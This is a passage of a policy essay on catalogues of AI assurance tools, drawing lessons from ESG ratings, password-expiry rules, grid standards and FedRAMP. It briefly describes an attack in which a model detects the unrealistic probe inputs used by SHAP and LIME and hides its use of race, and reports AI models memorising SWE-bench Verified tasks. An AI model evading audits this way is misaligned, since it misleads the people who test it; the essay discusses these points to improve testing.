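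The rewriting created a link between ratings and share returns that investors at the time could not have used. Companies with higher environmental and social scores had significantly higher returns afterwards in the rewritten data, but not in the original data. In the rewritten data, a company whose score was one standard deviation higher had returns almost one percentage point higher per year.

This can happen if a rater changes old scores after learning how companies turned out, which statisticians call look-ahead bias. Suppose a company had a score of 40 for 2015 and its share price doubled in 2016. If the rater later raises the 2015 score to 70, a researcher who downloads the data in 2021 will see a high score followed by an excellent year, although an investor in 2015 would have seen only the 40.

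In the rewritten data, companies with good returns in a given year tended to get higher environmental and social scores for that year. The researchers think Refinitiv had a motive to strengthen this link, because investors choose between raters partly by how well their scores predict returns. The two downloads are strong evidence that the scores changed and that the choice of version affects the result, but much weaker evidence about why the scores changed. A new method could strengthen the link with returns by accident, and Refinitiv has published only a general description of what it did.

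In January 2021, Refinitiv began selling a separate subscription to scores as they stood at each date, possibly in response to an earlier draft of the study. By then, more than a thousand academic articles had mentioned the ratings.

Grades for AI products could cause the same problem. If a directory like TrustedMCP lowered a connector's grade from A to D the day after an attack and kept no record of the A, a later study would wrongly count the D as a correct prediction of the attack.

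### The case for ratings

Defenders of the ratings can reply that raters measure different things on purpose. A pension fund for nurses may care more about public health than about board structure, and it can choose a rater with the same priorities. *Aggregate Confusion* accepts this for scope and weight, and even suggests that variety is useful because investors have different values. It does not accept it for measurement, where raters claim to describe the same attribute. The reply therefore covers a little under half of the disagreement in the main calculation, and rather more in the alternative one.

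Another reply is that many ratings are meant to measure financial risk rather than virtue. Boucher, Le Lann and colleagues (2023) cite the Global Reporting Initiative, which publishes standards for sustainability reports, as saying that most current rating systems assess how well a company manages sustainability issues that could affect its own finances. An oil company could deserve a high rating in such a system if it had prepared well for a carbon tax, regardless of how much oil it sold. Mirova, an asset manager, notes that the difference between risk to a company and the company's effect on the world is also central to new EU rules for raters.

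This reply is strong enough to change how one reads the study of plant sales. After selling a polluting plant, companies were about five percentage points less likely to face action from the Environmental Protection Agency, compared with an average likelihood of 7%. Their financial risk had fallen, so a rating of financial risk should have improved. The error would then lie with investors who bought the shares to reduce pollution, though the word "environmental" in the product's name makes that error easy to make. Their use of the rating would be off-label, like applying the four-fifths rule to loans.

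Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) say that ESG ratings contain useful information despite the noise, especially about share returns. The group includes all three researchers who wrote *Aggregate Confusion*. They treat each rating as an imperfect measurement of the same underlying quality.

Random errors in a rating make any real relationship look weaker than it is. In the simplest case, a researcher will on average estimate

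estimated effect = true effect × V(quality) / [V(quality) + V(error)]

where V stands for variance, a measure of how much something varies between companies. If errors vary as much as real quality does, the researcher will find only half the true effect. Someone with several ratings of each company can estimate the size of the errors and correct for them. However, the correction works best when raters' errors are independent. Raters who all trust the same glossy reports will make the same mistakes, and comparing them won't reveal it.

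The largest test, by Alves, Krueger and van Dijk (2025), found very little evidence that ESG ratings were related to share returns between 2001 and 2020. It covered more than 16,000 shares in 48 countries, with ratings from seven providers. The result was the same for upgrades and downgrades alone. This fits poorly with the MSCI research, which found that shares fell by an average of 2.8% in the year after a downgrade. The two studies cover different raters and periods, so both results could be right.

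Share returns are also a strange test of a rating's quality. A rating could predict oil spills perfectly and still not help investors make money if share prices already reflected the risk. The study of Moody's and S&P is a more relevant clue. It found that ratings became less informative about future ESG news, which means they had contained some information about it before.

Disagreement among ESG ratings may be worth keeping. Berg, Jay and colleagues oppose a single standard rating because it would entrench an imperfect measure, encourage companies to manipulate it and discourage research into better ones.

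### Where the comparison with catalogues breaks down

The gaming seen in ESG ratings is less likely in the OECD catalogue. ESG raters sell ratings of companies, but the OECD doesn't score tools or developers, so it can't inflate a client's grade or rewrite old scores. Higher ESG ratings have also helped companies borrow through green bonds, whereas using a listed tool doesn't get a company a cheaper loan.

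The OECD's conflicts of interest differ from those of ESG raters. It doesn't charge for a listing and has no obvious commercial reason to favour one vendor over another, but it lets the makers of tools describe their own products. ESG raters don't do this, though some let companies comment on a draft.

The lack of scores also makes disagreement between tools harder to detect. Researchers discovered how badly ESG raters disagree because the raters had scored the same 924 companies. The OECD catalogue contains no results to compare in this way. Two fairness tools could produce opposite results on the same hiring system for years, and visitors to the catalogue wouldn't know unless somebody ran both on the same data and published the comparison.

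The lessons from ESG ratings would become much more relevant if a buyer scored companies on their use of listed tools. Suppose a city council awarded software companies five points in a tender for each tool they used from the OECD catalogue. A company could install four tools, ignore the results and gain 20 points.

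## Why do weak methods stay on a list?

Weak methods mostly stay on lists because nobody has a strong reason to remove them, not because a listing keeps critics away. Official guidance continued to recommend mandatory regular password changes for years after researchers had published good evidence against them. At least five of the OECD catalogue entries that Kaye criticised in 2023 were still listed more than a year later.

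Ossification, the persistence of a listed method or requirement after evidence has turned against it, can have several causes:

- Nobody is responsible for removing bad entries.
- Users have invested in the method, for example by building it into their software.
- A change would make new results incomparable with old ones, or cast doubt on certificates that auditors have already issued.
- Critics have nowhere to send their evidence.

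The remedy depends on which of these causes applies. A complaints form, for example, doesn't help a company that knows a method is bad but has a customer who insists on it.

### How password expiry became a rule

In 2006, the computer scientist Gene Spafford tried to trace the rule's origin. As far as he could tell, some US defence contractors had estimated that a mainframe would take several months to try every possible password, so they told users to change passwords every month.

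In 1985 the US Department of Defense put similar reasoning into a formula:

P = L × R / S

P is the probability that an attacker guesses a password during its lifetime, L is that lifetime, R is how many guesses the attacker can make per unit of time, and S is the number of possible passwords. The department recommended a maximum lifetime of one year.

Suppose a password consists of six random lowercase letters, so S is about 309 million. An attacker who guesses ten times a minute makes 5.3 million guesses in a year and has a 1.7% chance of success. If the user changes the password every three months, P falls to 0.43%.

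This apparent improvement is misleading because P is the chance of guessing one password, and the user now has four a year. The chance of guessing at least one of them is 1 − (1 − 0.0043)⁴, still about 1.7%. So expiry does almost nothing here to stop an attacker from getting in. The better argument for expiry is that someone who has already stolen a password loses access when the user changes it.

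### Guessing the new password from the old one

Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter tested that argument in 2010. The University of North Carolina made users change their passwords every three months, and the researchers obtained the scrambled passwords from more than 10,000 closed accounts. They unscrambled about 60% of these passwords. For over 7,700 accounts, they then knew an old password and could try to work out a later one.

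Many people had changed their passwords as little as possible. Someone with the password "tarheels#1" might capitalise one letter or add another 1 at the end. The researchers wrote a program that learned which changes were most common and tried those first. For 17% of the accounts, it could guess the next password from an old one in fewer than five tries, so an attacker could succeed on an ordinary login page before the site locked the account. An attacker who had also stolen the file of scrambled passwords could test guesses much faster, and would have found the new password within three seconds for 41% of the accounts.

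The study covered only one university, and the researchers could only use passwords they had managed to unscramble, so people with strong passwords were under-represented. Expiry would also have locked out some thieves, since many of the new passwords were harder to guess, but this partial protection required users to choose a new password every three months.

Sonia Chiasson and Paul van Oorschot added a theoretical argument in 2015. An attacker with time to try every possible password once is certain to find one that never changes. If the user keeps switching to completely random new passwords, the attacker's chance of success falls only to about 63%. Real users get less benefit because they make predictable changes, such as adding a 1 at the end.

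### The lag

| When | Who turned against routine expiry | Years since the 2010 study |
|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | The British intelligence agency GCHQ, in advice to organisations | 5 |
| June 2017 | NIST, which said services *should not* require it | Almost 7 |
| May 2019 | Microsoft, in its recommended settings for Windows | 8½ |
| February 2020 | Germany's cybersecurity agency | 9 |
| Summer 2025 | NIST, which said services *shall not* require it | Almost 15 |

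NIST uses "should not" for a recommendation and "shall not" for a rule that an organization must follow to claim compliance with the guideline. Both versions still require a new password if there is evidence that someone has stolen the old one.

Some of this delay was reasonable. A standards body shouldn't rewrite its advice after every new paper, and in 2010 fewer organisations had alternatives such as codes sent to a phone. Five years of caution is defensible, but it is harder to defend the rules that remained after NIST, Microsoft and two European governments had all changed their positions.

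The card industry's current standard still requires a password change every 90 days if a password is the only login check, unless the company continuously assesses the security of its accounts. This rule covers much less than it used to, because the standard now requires a second check for most access to card data. The power grid's rules require a password change at least every 15 months where a password is the only check.

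In Germany, Eva Gerlitz and colleagues surveyed companies before and after the government dropped its recommendation that passwords expire. In 2023, three years after the change, 45% of respondents said their companies still made passwords expire. The researchers recruited people through the cybersecurity agency's own newsletter, so the figure for all German companies may well be higher.

### Why companies kept it

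Companies hadn't invested much in password expiry, and turning it off costs almost nothing and saves the help desk some calls. A bad rule can evidently survive even when none of its users would lose money if it were removed.

Gerlitz and colleagues found two main reasons why companies kept password expiry. Some respondents still believed that it made their companies safer, and others said that somebody else required it. NIST can rewrite its guideline, but no one is responsible for updating the contracts, audit questionnaires and company policies that borrowed the old advice. A security manager who has read the research may still have to keep the rule to pass an audit.

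Organisations also took each other's habits as evidence. When Lorrie Cranor became chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission in 2016, she noticed that the agency was publicly advising people to change their passwords often. When she asked the social media team why, they told her it must be good advice because the agency made its own staff do it every 60 days.

Cranor, who had researched passwords for years, took the evidence to the agency's information security chiefs. By that August she no longer had to change two of her six government passwords. An expert with a senior job at the agency could get part of a bad rule removed within months, but most critics have no such access. The researchers who tried to report flaws in security standards found no clear process for doing so.

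### Why grid rules fall behind

The power grid's password rule is part of a larger problem. For their 2025 study, Sahin and colleagues interviewed 22 American professionals who worked with the grid's cybersecurity standards. Half had helped draft standards, so many of the complaints came from people who knew the process firsthand.

Sixteen said that detailed rules become outdated, and potentially insecure, unless someone updates them often. One pointed to the rule that passwords must have at least eight characters of three or more types, such as capitals and digits. Security experts now tend to prefer long passphrases. A passphrase of five words drawn at random from a list of 7,776 has about 4,700 times as many possible combinations as eight random keyboard characters, but it breaks the rule if it is all in lowercase.

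Seventeen participants said drafting by consensus is slow because so many organisations have to agree. One estimated a standard takes two to four years to come into force, and five worried that it might no longer be relevant by then. The drafters are volunteers with other jobs, and a team of 20 may struggle to find a date when enough members can meet. Six participants complained that technology vendors had too many seats compared with the power companies that must follow the rules. One participant had seen small utilities send people to drafting teams just to make sure a new standard wouldn't apply to them.

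Penalties slow the drafting further. If a company can be fined over the wording of a rule, its lawyers have good reason to fight about that wording. One participant described a lawyer arguing over a single word after engineers had agreed on a change. Five participants suggested that lower stakes in audits would make the standards easier to update.

There are good reasons to introduce new rules slowly, however. Some small power stations exist to restart the grid after a blackout. If an expensive new rule drove them out of business, the grid would become less reliable. The federal regulator once forced through a standard on network monitoring in about a year, but one participant doubted that people understood how much it would require of utilities.

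The interviews also show how proving compliance can displace the work the rules are for. All 22 participants said preparing for an audit took a lot of time, and one knew of a company that had spent about 2,000 hours gathering evidence, roughly a year's work for one person. Sixteen said some utilities pull staff away from operations and maintenance to prepare for audits. Ten thought the security benefit didn't justify the effort. Some companies rehearse with mock audits, in which a colleague plays a hostile auditor and then a friendly one who tries to get staff to say too much.

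Every 35 days, a utility must review all its sources of software updates and document that it has done so. Many vendors don't label which updates concern security, so employees have to work it out themselves. One participant, who had been an auditor, consultant, implementer and drafter, called this probably the biggest waste of time in the standards.

Some of these people would otherwise have been looking for weaknesses, including in the rules. But this is an inference, because Sahin and colleagues didn't measure security. They recruited partly through their own networks, and 19 of the 22 participants had worked on implementing the standards, so those participants had reason to dislike paperwork. Even so, all 22 thought the standards gave the industry a useful baseline, and they wanted the rules improved rather than reduced in number.

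### What happened to the criticised OECD entries

No consensus process prevents the OECD from changing its catalogue. Its staff could add a sentence to an entry in a minute.

The entries for SHAP and LIME were still listed in February 2026, more than two years after the World Privacy Forum's review. The OECD's entries *Aequitas* and *Black Box Auditing and Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*, which describe fairness toolkits that use the four-fifths threshold, were still available in December 2025. The OECD still listed AI Fairness 360 in April 2025. It is unclear what has happened to the other ten entries Kaye named.

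The entries for SHAP, LIME and the first two toolkits carried the OECD's general disclaimer but no warning about the methods. The OECD calls LIME "a powerful tool" that helps people understand and trust decisions in healthcare, finance and law.

A warning can be short. The Alan Turing Institute's *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations*, an entry in another catalogue of assurance techniques, describes the same method and lists four limitations, including unstable explanations and the difficulty of choosing a neighbourhood. A reader learns in under a minute what to ask a vendor.

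### Updated but not checked

Someone appears to have rewritten the SHAP entry, so it is a useful test of whether updating improves quality. The OECD originally said briefly that the method gives each feature an importance value and that its inventors had proved some theoretical results. In the newer version, which is longer and more favourable, the OECD calls SHAP "theoretically sound" and says it divides up a prediction "fairly".

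The new description also mistakenly lists feature independence as one of the method's desirable properties, along with local accuracy and consistency. In the 2017 paper that introduced SHAP, the third property is missingness, which means that a feature absent from the input gets no credit. Some versions of SHAP assume feature independence to simplify the calculation, which is a known weakness because the assumption is often false.

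The numbers are doubtful too. The OECD gives both SHAP and LIME 18,717 citations, 11,500 GitHub stars and 1,800 forks. The two methods have separate papers and code, so at least one set of figures is almost certainly wrong. In May 2026, the OECD's *mlr* entry had the name of a general machine learning package but a description of LIME. Such errors are easy to spot, and a regular reviewer would probably have corrected them.

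The OECD's rule for removing entries that go two years without an update would not have caught any of these problems, and it is doubtful whether the OECD applies it consistently. In March 2025, ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed May 2023 as the date of the last change to BlackBoxAuditing's code. If the code did not change again, it had gone about two and a half years without an update by December 2025, when the tool was still in the catalogue. That doesn't prove that the OECD broke its rule, because someone could have updated the catalogue entry without changing the code.

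The same question applies to *Audit-AI (Bias Testing for Generalized Machine Learning Applications)*, which the OECD still listed in December 2025. The hiring software company pymetrics made the tool and uploaded its latest release with programming software from 2020, so the release is probably about that old. The tool also uses the four-fifths rule, though Kaye didn't name it among the 15. On its page for *audit-AI*, pymetrics suggests applying the tests to predictions of credit scores and of whether prisoners will reoffend. It wrongly describes the four-fifths ratio as a legal requirement. To its credit, it combines the ratio with tests of statistical significance and says that the right threshold depends on the field.

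Aequitas, by contrast, is well maintained. ecosyste.ms recorded a change to its code in January 2026. An update rule would keep it, although better code doesn't make an American hiring threshold suitable for other decisions. Old code can stop working or develop security holes, so its age is worth checking, but it is weak evidence about construct validity.

### Where a critic can go

If the OECD has built the reporting channel that Karine Perset mentioned to Andrews, it is hard to find. On the catalogue's front page in August 2026, the OECD invited visitors to submit a tool but not to report a problem with one. The catalogue's methodology page, as of July 2026, described how to contribute tools, metrics and use cases, and had a general contact link.

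A critic of a listed tool could try the link for modifying its entry, though the OECD doesn't say on the entry who may use the link or what happens next. A critic who has used the tool could also submit a use case describing what went wrong, but neither Aequitas nor BlackBoxAuditing had any use cases by December 2025.

The criticised entries probably remain unchanged because nobody at the OECD has the task of acting on evidence that a listed method is weak. The lack of a complaints form can't be the main reason, since the OECD had already accepted the criticism. Its inability to vet every tool may explain why it lists weak methods, but not why the entries Kaye had named still lacked warnings, since adding one to all 15 would take perhaps a day.

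The other causes seem less important for the OECD, which issues no certificates and publishes no scores that a change would disrupt. Users may well have invested in SHAP, as the makers of AI Verify did when they built it into their software, but a warning in the catalogue wouldn't stop them from using it.

### A test its makers retired

Some lists do change quickly. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks based on real problems from GitHub. An AI model has to fix the code, and automatic tests check the result. OpenAI released it in August 2024 with the researchers behind the original SWE-bench, after professional developers screened out unclear or unfair tasks. AI companies soon quoted their scores on it whenever they launched a model.

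In June 2025, Shanchao Liang and colleagues published evidence that models might be remembering the tasks. They gave models only the description of a problem and asked which file contained the fault. The best result was 76% on SWE-bench Verified but 53% on projects outside the benchmark. A model that worked out the answers should have done about equally well on both, unless the outside projects were harder.

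OpenAI announced in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. It had audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed, and found that at least 59% had faulty tests. For example, a test might require a new function to have a particular name that the task never mentions, so a programmer who fixes the problem but chooses another name will fail. Because OpenAI audited only tasks that its model often failed, 59% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark, but it means that at least 16% of the 500 tasks were faulty. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original solutions from memory. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same.

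This took about eight months from the 2025 study, compared with almost seven years for NIST's first change on passwords. OpenAI had helped make the benchmark, so it had some responsibility for it, and its engineers could check the tasks. The tasks and tests were public, so critics and OpenAI's staff could identify exactly what was wrong. A harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, was ready to replace it.

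OpenAI also had little to lose. The best models were already scoring around 80%, so another point or two meant little. Developers gave up an easy comparison with models from 2024, but no company's certificate or legal defence depended on the score. OpenAI would have found it much harder to retire the benchmark if government contracts had required a score of 70% for five years.

### Did listing help the critics?

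Defenders of the catalogue can point out that Kaye was able to find 15 weak entries because the OECD had published them. This is a strong reply to the claim that a listing shields a method from scrutiny. Her criticism came within two years of the entries for Aequitas and AI Fairness 360, which she dates to February 2022.

However, Kaye relied on earlier research, not the catalogue, to decide which weak methods to look for. Researchers had criticised SHAP by 2020 and the simplified four-fifths rule by 2022. The catalogue helped her see where these methods had spread, but that only matters if somebody acts on it.

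A narrower worry is more plausible: the listing hasn't silenced a method's critics, but some readers may never hear of them. Someone who looks up SHAP in the catalogue sees thousands of citations and a favourable description, with no sign that anyone has objected. It is unclear how much difference this makes, because SHAP and LIME would probably remain popular even if the OECD removed them. Researchers could test this by adding a warning to some entries but not others and seeing whether it changes which tools people choose.

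## What would make a catalogue harder to misuse?

The simplest way to make a catalogue harder to misuse is to state in each entry what the tool is for, where it fails and when someone last checked the evidence. Much of this information is already in published research, so collecting it would take little work, but it only helps people who read the entry. A host could keep out more weak methods by testing tools before listing them, but this would take far more work and give buyers more reason to treat a listing as an endorsement.

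### What a host could ask for

The World Privacy Forum's review contains a detailed proposal for organisations that host catalogues. Kaye started from the OECD's 2021 framework for describing tools and added items from product documentation standards, consumer safety law and data protection law. The expanded framework has ten headings, and four of the items under them address problems that catalogues already have.

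| Item | What the entry would contain | Mistake it might prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Context of use | The setting the tool was made for | Applying a US hiring threshold to loans |
| Validity and reliability | Evidence that the tool achieves its own purpose and the policy's | Taking a popular method for a proven one |
| Conflicts of interest | Who paid for the tool and whose products it promotes | Reading a vendor's description as a neutral one |
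| Update process | How often the makers revise the tool | Relying on abandoned code |

Kaye leaves open who would fill in these items and how much evidence would be enough. If makers describe the validity of their own tools, their answers will probably be as flattering as the grades they gave themselves in the OECD's worked examples. User reviews and ratings, another of the items, could be bought, as GitHub stars have been.

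It is unclear whether any catalogue has adopted the framework, so there is no evidence of its effects. The World Privacy Forum wanted NIST and the OECD to lead standard-setting, as Biometric Update's *WPF calls for NIST and OECD to take over standard-setting* reported when the review came out.

### A cycle of testing

Kaye also recommends a routine called plan-do-check-act, which is part of ISO 9001, a widely used standard for quality management. For a toolkit that tests lending models for bias, it might work like this:

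1. **Plan.** The host establishes what the toolkit is supposed to detect, picks several realistic sets of loan data, and sets a pass mark in advance. For example, the toolkit might have to find deliberately planted bias in 90 of 100 models.
2. **Do.** Testers run the toolkit on those models and also try to fool it.
3. **Check.** Outside experts examine the test itself, including whether the testers used enough datasets and settings.
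4. **Act.** The host publishes the method and results where ordinary users will see them, the makers fix what they can, and the cycle starts again.

Trying to fool a tool can reveal faults that normal use doesn't. Kaye's example is an early attack on SHAP and LIME. Both methods test a model on altered cases, many of them unrealistic, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. A dishonest developer can build a model that uses race to decide on real applicants but detects these unrealistic cases and ignores race in them. The explanation will then make it look as if race hardly mattered.

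The cycle could also become a formality. An ISO 9001 certificate covers how an organisation manages quality but doesn't guarantee that its products are good. Similarly, a catalogue host could hold a meeting for each of the four steps every year and never remove a tool. The pass mark is the best protection against this, because a host that has published it in advance will find it awkward to keep a tool that fails with a score of 60.

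### One entry, rewritten

The OECD's entry for SHAP contains praise for the method but no warnings. A more useful entry might look like the example below. Its dates and missing declarations are invented, but the failures come from published research.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool | SHAP, free software that estimates how much each input contributed to a model's prediction |
| Intended use | Helping developers look for faults in a model, which they then confirm in some other way |
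| Not sufficient for | Showing that a model doesn't discriminate, or telling a rejected applicant what to change |
| Known failures | When inputs overlap, the credit each one gets depends on the settings. A developer can build a model that hides its use of an input. In one survey, many data scientists could not say accurately what the values meant. |
| Report with every result | How the software filled in missing inputs, which data it used for comparison, and the software version |
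| Evidence | Mathematical proofs about how the credit adds up, and published studies of the failures above. Nobody has submitted a study of whether using SHAP leads to fairer or safer systems. |
| Interests | The maintainers have not yet declared their employers and funders |
| Last checked | 1 December 2026, by a named reviewer with no stake in the tool |
| Expires | 1 December 2027, or when a major new version comes out |

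The expiry date applies to the evidence. If no reviewer has reread the research by then, the host marks the entry as out of date. Under the OECD's current rule, any edit within two years keeps an entry in the catalogue, even if the edit makes the entry worse. The one-year period is arbitrary, and a paper checklist could reasonably have longer than fast-changing software.

Someone who knew the research could write this entry in a day, but a candid entry looks worse than the others. If SHAP's entry were the only one to list failures, a buyer might choose an obscure rival that looks clean because nobody has studied it. To prevent this, the host would have to fill the empty fields in every other entry with something like "no evidence submitted". Refinitiv made a similar change when it began giving companies a score of zero for certain items they didn't report.

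Readers may also ignore the warnings, as shoppers seem to do with the notices on dietary supplements. A specific warning is probably more useful than the OECD's general disclaimer, but this is an untested guess.

### Evidence that updates itself

FedRAMP, which certifies cloud services for the US government, is trying a more ambitious approach called FedRAMP 20x. Companies must show that they meet a set of Key Security Indicators, using automated checks where they can. Under the older route, Rev5, they described their security in long documents that assessors checked once a year. To show that logins were secure, for example, a company might have written that its administrators use multifactor authentication. Under 20x, it could run a program every night that checks each administrator's account and records how many lack it.

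According to Bright Defense's *FedRAMP 20x Reshapes Federal Cloud Certification*, the number of checks depends on the class of certificate. For Class B, a company should have at least one automated check per indicator. For Class C, which roughly corresponds to the old "moderate" level, it must have at least two and supply six months of past results. That history makes it harder to neglect security all year and fix everything just before an inspection. Certified companies must also submit quarterly reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

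FedRAMP tested this in two pilots. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* states that 26 companies submitted complete applications in the summer of 2025 and that staff managed to review only 13 of them in that phase. Quality ranged from extremely high to "terribly confusing". The second pilot, which ended in March 2026, had 14 qualifying applications. In June, FedRAMP announced in *Propelling Change* (2026) that 20x was open to all cloud providers. Its updated rules become mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027, and it will stop taking new applications under Rev5 on 11 June 2027.

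By early November 2026 the new route was working, but on a small scale. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, reported that the AI company Perplexity had just received the first full Class C certificate under the new rules. Seven products had the entry-level Class A, none had a full Class B or the highest class, and nearly 100 were in progress. A couple of dozen others had certificates from the pilots.

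In its account of the second pilot, FedRAMP (2026) wrote that the approach frees security teams from "the tyranny of checkbox compliance". FedRAMP was judging its own programme, and its accounts of the pilots include no comparison of breaches at companies on the old and new routes. It is too early for such a comparison to mean much. In the same account, FedRAMP admits that assessors were unsure how deeply to test. A company can also treat "at least two automated checks per indicator" as a box to tick, by choosing two checks it knows it will pass. An assessor who reads the code behind the checks could catch this, and FedRAMP found that reviews went faster when assessors had read the code.

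FedRAMP also plans to update its rules every year, which directly addresses the risk of the rules becoming outdated and rigid. Companies will have to keep up with the changes, and those in the first pilot already found they needed their engineers heavily involved.

The US defence department announced a similar change in September 2025. It said its existing risk framework relied too much on static checklists and manual work. The replacement, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, has five phases from design to operation and emphasises automation and continuous monitoring. It is unclear how many defence systems have since been approved under the new approach, so the announcement shows dissatisfaction with checklists but does not yet show that the replacement solves the problem.

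An AI catalogue could borrow part of this. Its host could rerun every listed software toolkit on the same data whenever a new version is released, and flag any that crash or give different answers. This would work only for software, and it would catch broken code much more easily than an unsuitable method. A program that correctly calculates the four-fifths ratio would pass even on loan data, although the ratio was designed for employment decisions.

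### Rules for the people who rate

The European Union's regulation on ESG ratings entered into force in January 2025 and has applied since 2 July 2026. Firms that sell ESG ratings in the EU need authorisation from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, with lighter rules for small firms. Rating firms must publish information about their methods, including whether a rating covers the risks to a company, the company's effect on the world, or both. That should help investors who buy a rating of financial risk thinking it measures pollution.

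The regulation also limits conflicts of interest. A rater can't sell consulting, audits or credit ratings from the same legal entity, though another company in its group may do so. This rule might not have prevented the favouritism that Li and colleagues found, since Vigeo Eiris was a separate company from its majority owner, Moody's.

The EU doesn't tell raters which method to use, so most of their disagreement will remain, although outsiders should be able to see more of the reasons for it. Established raters had until early November 2026 to apply for authorisation, and nobody can yet say whether ratings have improved.

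A catalogue could similarly require anyone who writes or reviews an entry to declare any financial interest in the tool. This is one of the easiest items on Kaye's list to adopt. The OECD already asks contributors how they are related to the tool, so it would mostly need to display the answer prominently and ask about financial interests.

### Training the assessors

The British government's 2025 roadmap addresses a different weakness: nobody knows whether the people selling AI assurance are good at it. The government considered certifying individual practitioners, certifying processes such as bias audits, and accrediting whole firms. It decided to start with individuals.

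It objected to the other two mainly because the market is too young. There are few standards to accredit firms against, and a process certificate could lock in a method while best practice is still changing. Certification is also slow and expensive. The roadmap cites a survey about the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of technology products, where approval took six months to a year on average and many firms opted out because of the cost.

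Progress has been modest. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reported that a consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for IT, was launched in June 2026. In its first year it is supposed to write a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills assessors need. Both were still in preparation in September, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026). The government also promised £11 million for new assurance methods, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. The OECD's policy database lists the *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) as active, but in late September techUK still described the fund as about to open.

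Better training would prevent some errors. More than half of the New York bias audits contained a ratio above 1, which a competent auditor should have recognised as impossible. But training doesn't change who pays the auditor, and it doesn't improve the tools. The National Physical Laboratory, which maintains Britain's measurement standards, may do more to improve them through its new Centre for AI Measurement. One of the centre's aims is to help trustworthy assurance tools reach the market faster, which may make it less willing to publish unfavourable findings about tools.

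Trained assessors also need a procedure. Kim and colleagues have built a prototype for independent assessors, with interview questions for everyone involved in an AI system, a rubric of good practice and a template for the final report. They tried it on a document-tagging tool at a large private company and on a public agency's system for allocating housing help, then interviewed six experts about it. They call the results early evidence that the procedure is usable and reveals problems specific to each system. They ran both trials themselves and don't claim to have shown that a better process causes better outcomes, but most listed tools have less documented testing.

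The law professor Tiedrich (2026) argues in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's blog, that today's tests of AI often fail to predict how systems behave in real use. Sometimes the scores are inflated or the test conditions are too unlike the real world. The post presents Tiedrich's views, not OECD policy. If Tiedrich is right, a catalogue entry should record where the evidence was collected, because a toolkit that works on a tidy research dataset may not work on a bank's own records.

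### The trouble with a stricter gate

In all the proposals that involve testing, a stricter test keeps out weak tools but also makes a listing more valuable, so buyers will trust it more and check less, and vendors will try harder to get in. Loosening the test lets in more bad tools, but gives buyers less reason to trust a listing.

A made-up example shows what the argument depends on. Suppose 60 good tools and 40 weak ones apply to a catalogue. An open list accepts them all, while a strict screening process rejects 80% of the weak tools and, by mistake, 10% of the good ones. Buyers choose a listed tool at random. Some then check it themselves, and if the tool is weak, the check always reveals it.

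| | Open list | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|
| Good tools listed | 60 | 54 |
| Weak tools listed | 40 | 8 |
| Share of listed tools that are weak | 40% | 13% |
| Buyers who check for themselves | 70% | 10% |
| Buyers who end up with a weak tool | 12% | 12% |

Here the gate achieves nothing, because buyers check less as the list improves and this cancels out the gain. This result assumes that 70% of people who use an open list are careful. If only 10% are, 36% of open-list users end up with a weak tool, and the strict gate is three times as good.

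The pessimistic figure seems closer to the truth. Holistic AI called its products "approved" after a process that didn't test them, which suggests that an open list can attract unearned trust too. Most buyers lack the skills to check a fairness toolkit. Many probably don't check now, so the fear that strict entry requirements would make them careless is weaker than it looks.

Gaming is the more serious worry. If vendors learn to get half of the weak tools onto the strict list, it will contain 20 weak tools out of 74, and about 24% of buyers who use it will end up with one, twice as many as before. Vendors could do this by tuning a tool to the host's test data, much as models memorized the answers to SWE-bench Verified. A host can guard against this by publishing its method but keeping some of the test data secret until it has replacement data.

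FedRAMP shows how valuable a certificate can become when the requirements for getting it are strict. Its draft rules from May 2026 forbid agencies to impose extra security requirements on a certified service unless a senior official finds a demonstrable need (FedRAMP, 2026). This spares companies from answering the same questions for 30 agencies, but it also discourages agencies from doing their own checks. Edwards (2026), in *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*, reports that the US Department of Veterans Affairs clarified in July that companies can win its cloud contracts without already having a certificate. Some people evidently believed they couldn't even compete for the work without one.

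### Three kinds of catalogue

A host that wants to do better than an open list has at least three options.

| Design | Main benefit | Likeliest abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Strict gate | Keeps out many weak tools | Vendors tune tools to the test and advertise the listing as approval |
| Open list with graded evidence | Separates proven claims from unproven ones | Vendors quote the grade and leave out what it applies to |
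| Open list with published negative results | Warns buyers about known failures | Rivals submit hostile tests, and unstudied tools look clean |

In medicine, reviewers use a system called GRADE to rate how certain they are about a particular effect of a treatment, from very low to high. Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating, which reviewers lower for problems such as small samples or patients who differ from the ones the doctor is treating. Each rating applies to a specific claim, so the same drug can have strong evidence for lowering blood pressure and weak evidence for preventing strokes.

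An AI catalogue should rate each tool separately for each use. SHAP might get a fairly good rating for helping developers find faults and the lowest rating for showing that a model is fair. A single grade for the whole tool would repeat the mistakes of ESG ratings, and vendors would advertise it on their websites.

Even careful wording can lose its qualifications when others repeat it. Kaye's count of flawed governance tools included some that only mentioned a criticised method. The British government's roadmap dropped the difference between mentioning a method and using it when it suggested that "as much as 38% of AI governance tools" may use metrics that could result in harm. A sales team is likely to shorten "moderate evidence for debugging" in the same way.

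Negative results are harder to turn into advertising, and many already exist. A host could link to published criticism of a tool, let its makers reply, and require anyone who submits a new test to share the data and code so others can repeat it. The host should also publish tests that a tool passed, and mark tools that nobody has tested. Otherwise famous tools would look worst because researchers have studied them most.

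The best choice for the OECD is probably an open list that includes any negative results for each tool, plus proper testing of the few tools that many people rely on. Strict entry requirements for the whole catalogue would exclude many small makers and take years to set up. Grading the evidence is also worthwhile, but it requires expert judgement on every claim, so it could start with the same few tools.

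### Who would pay for the testing

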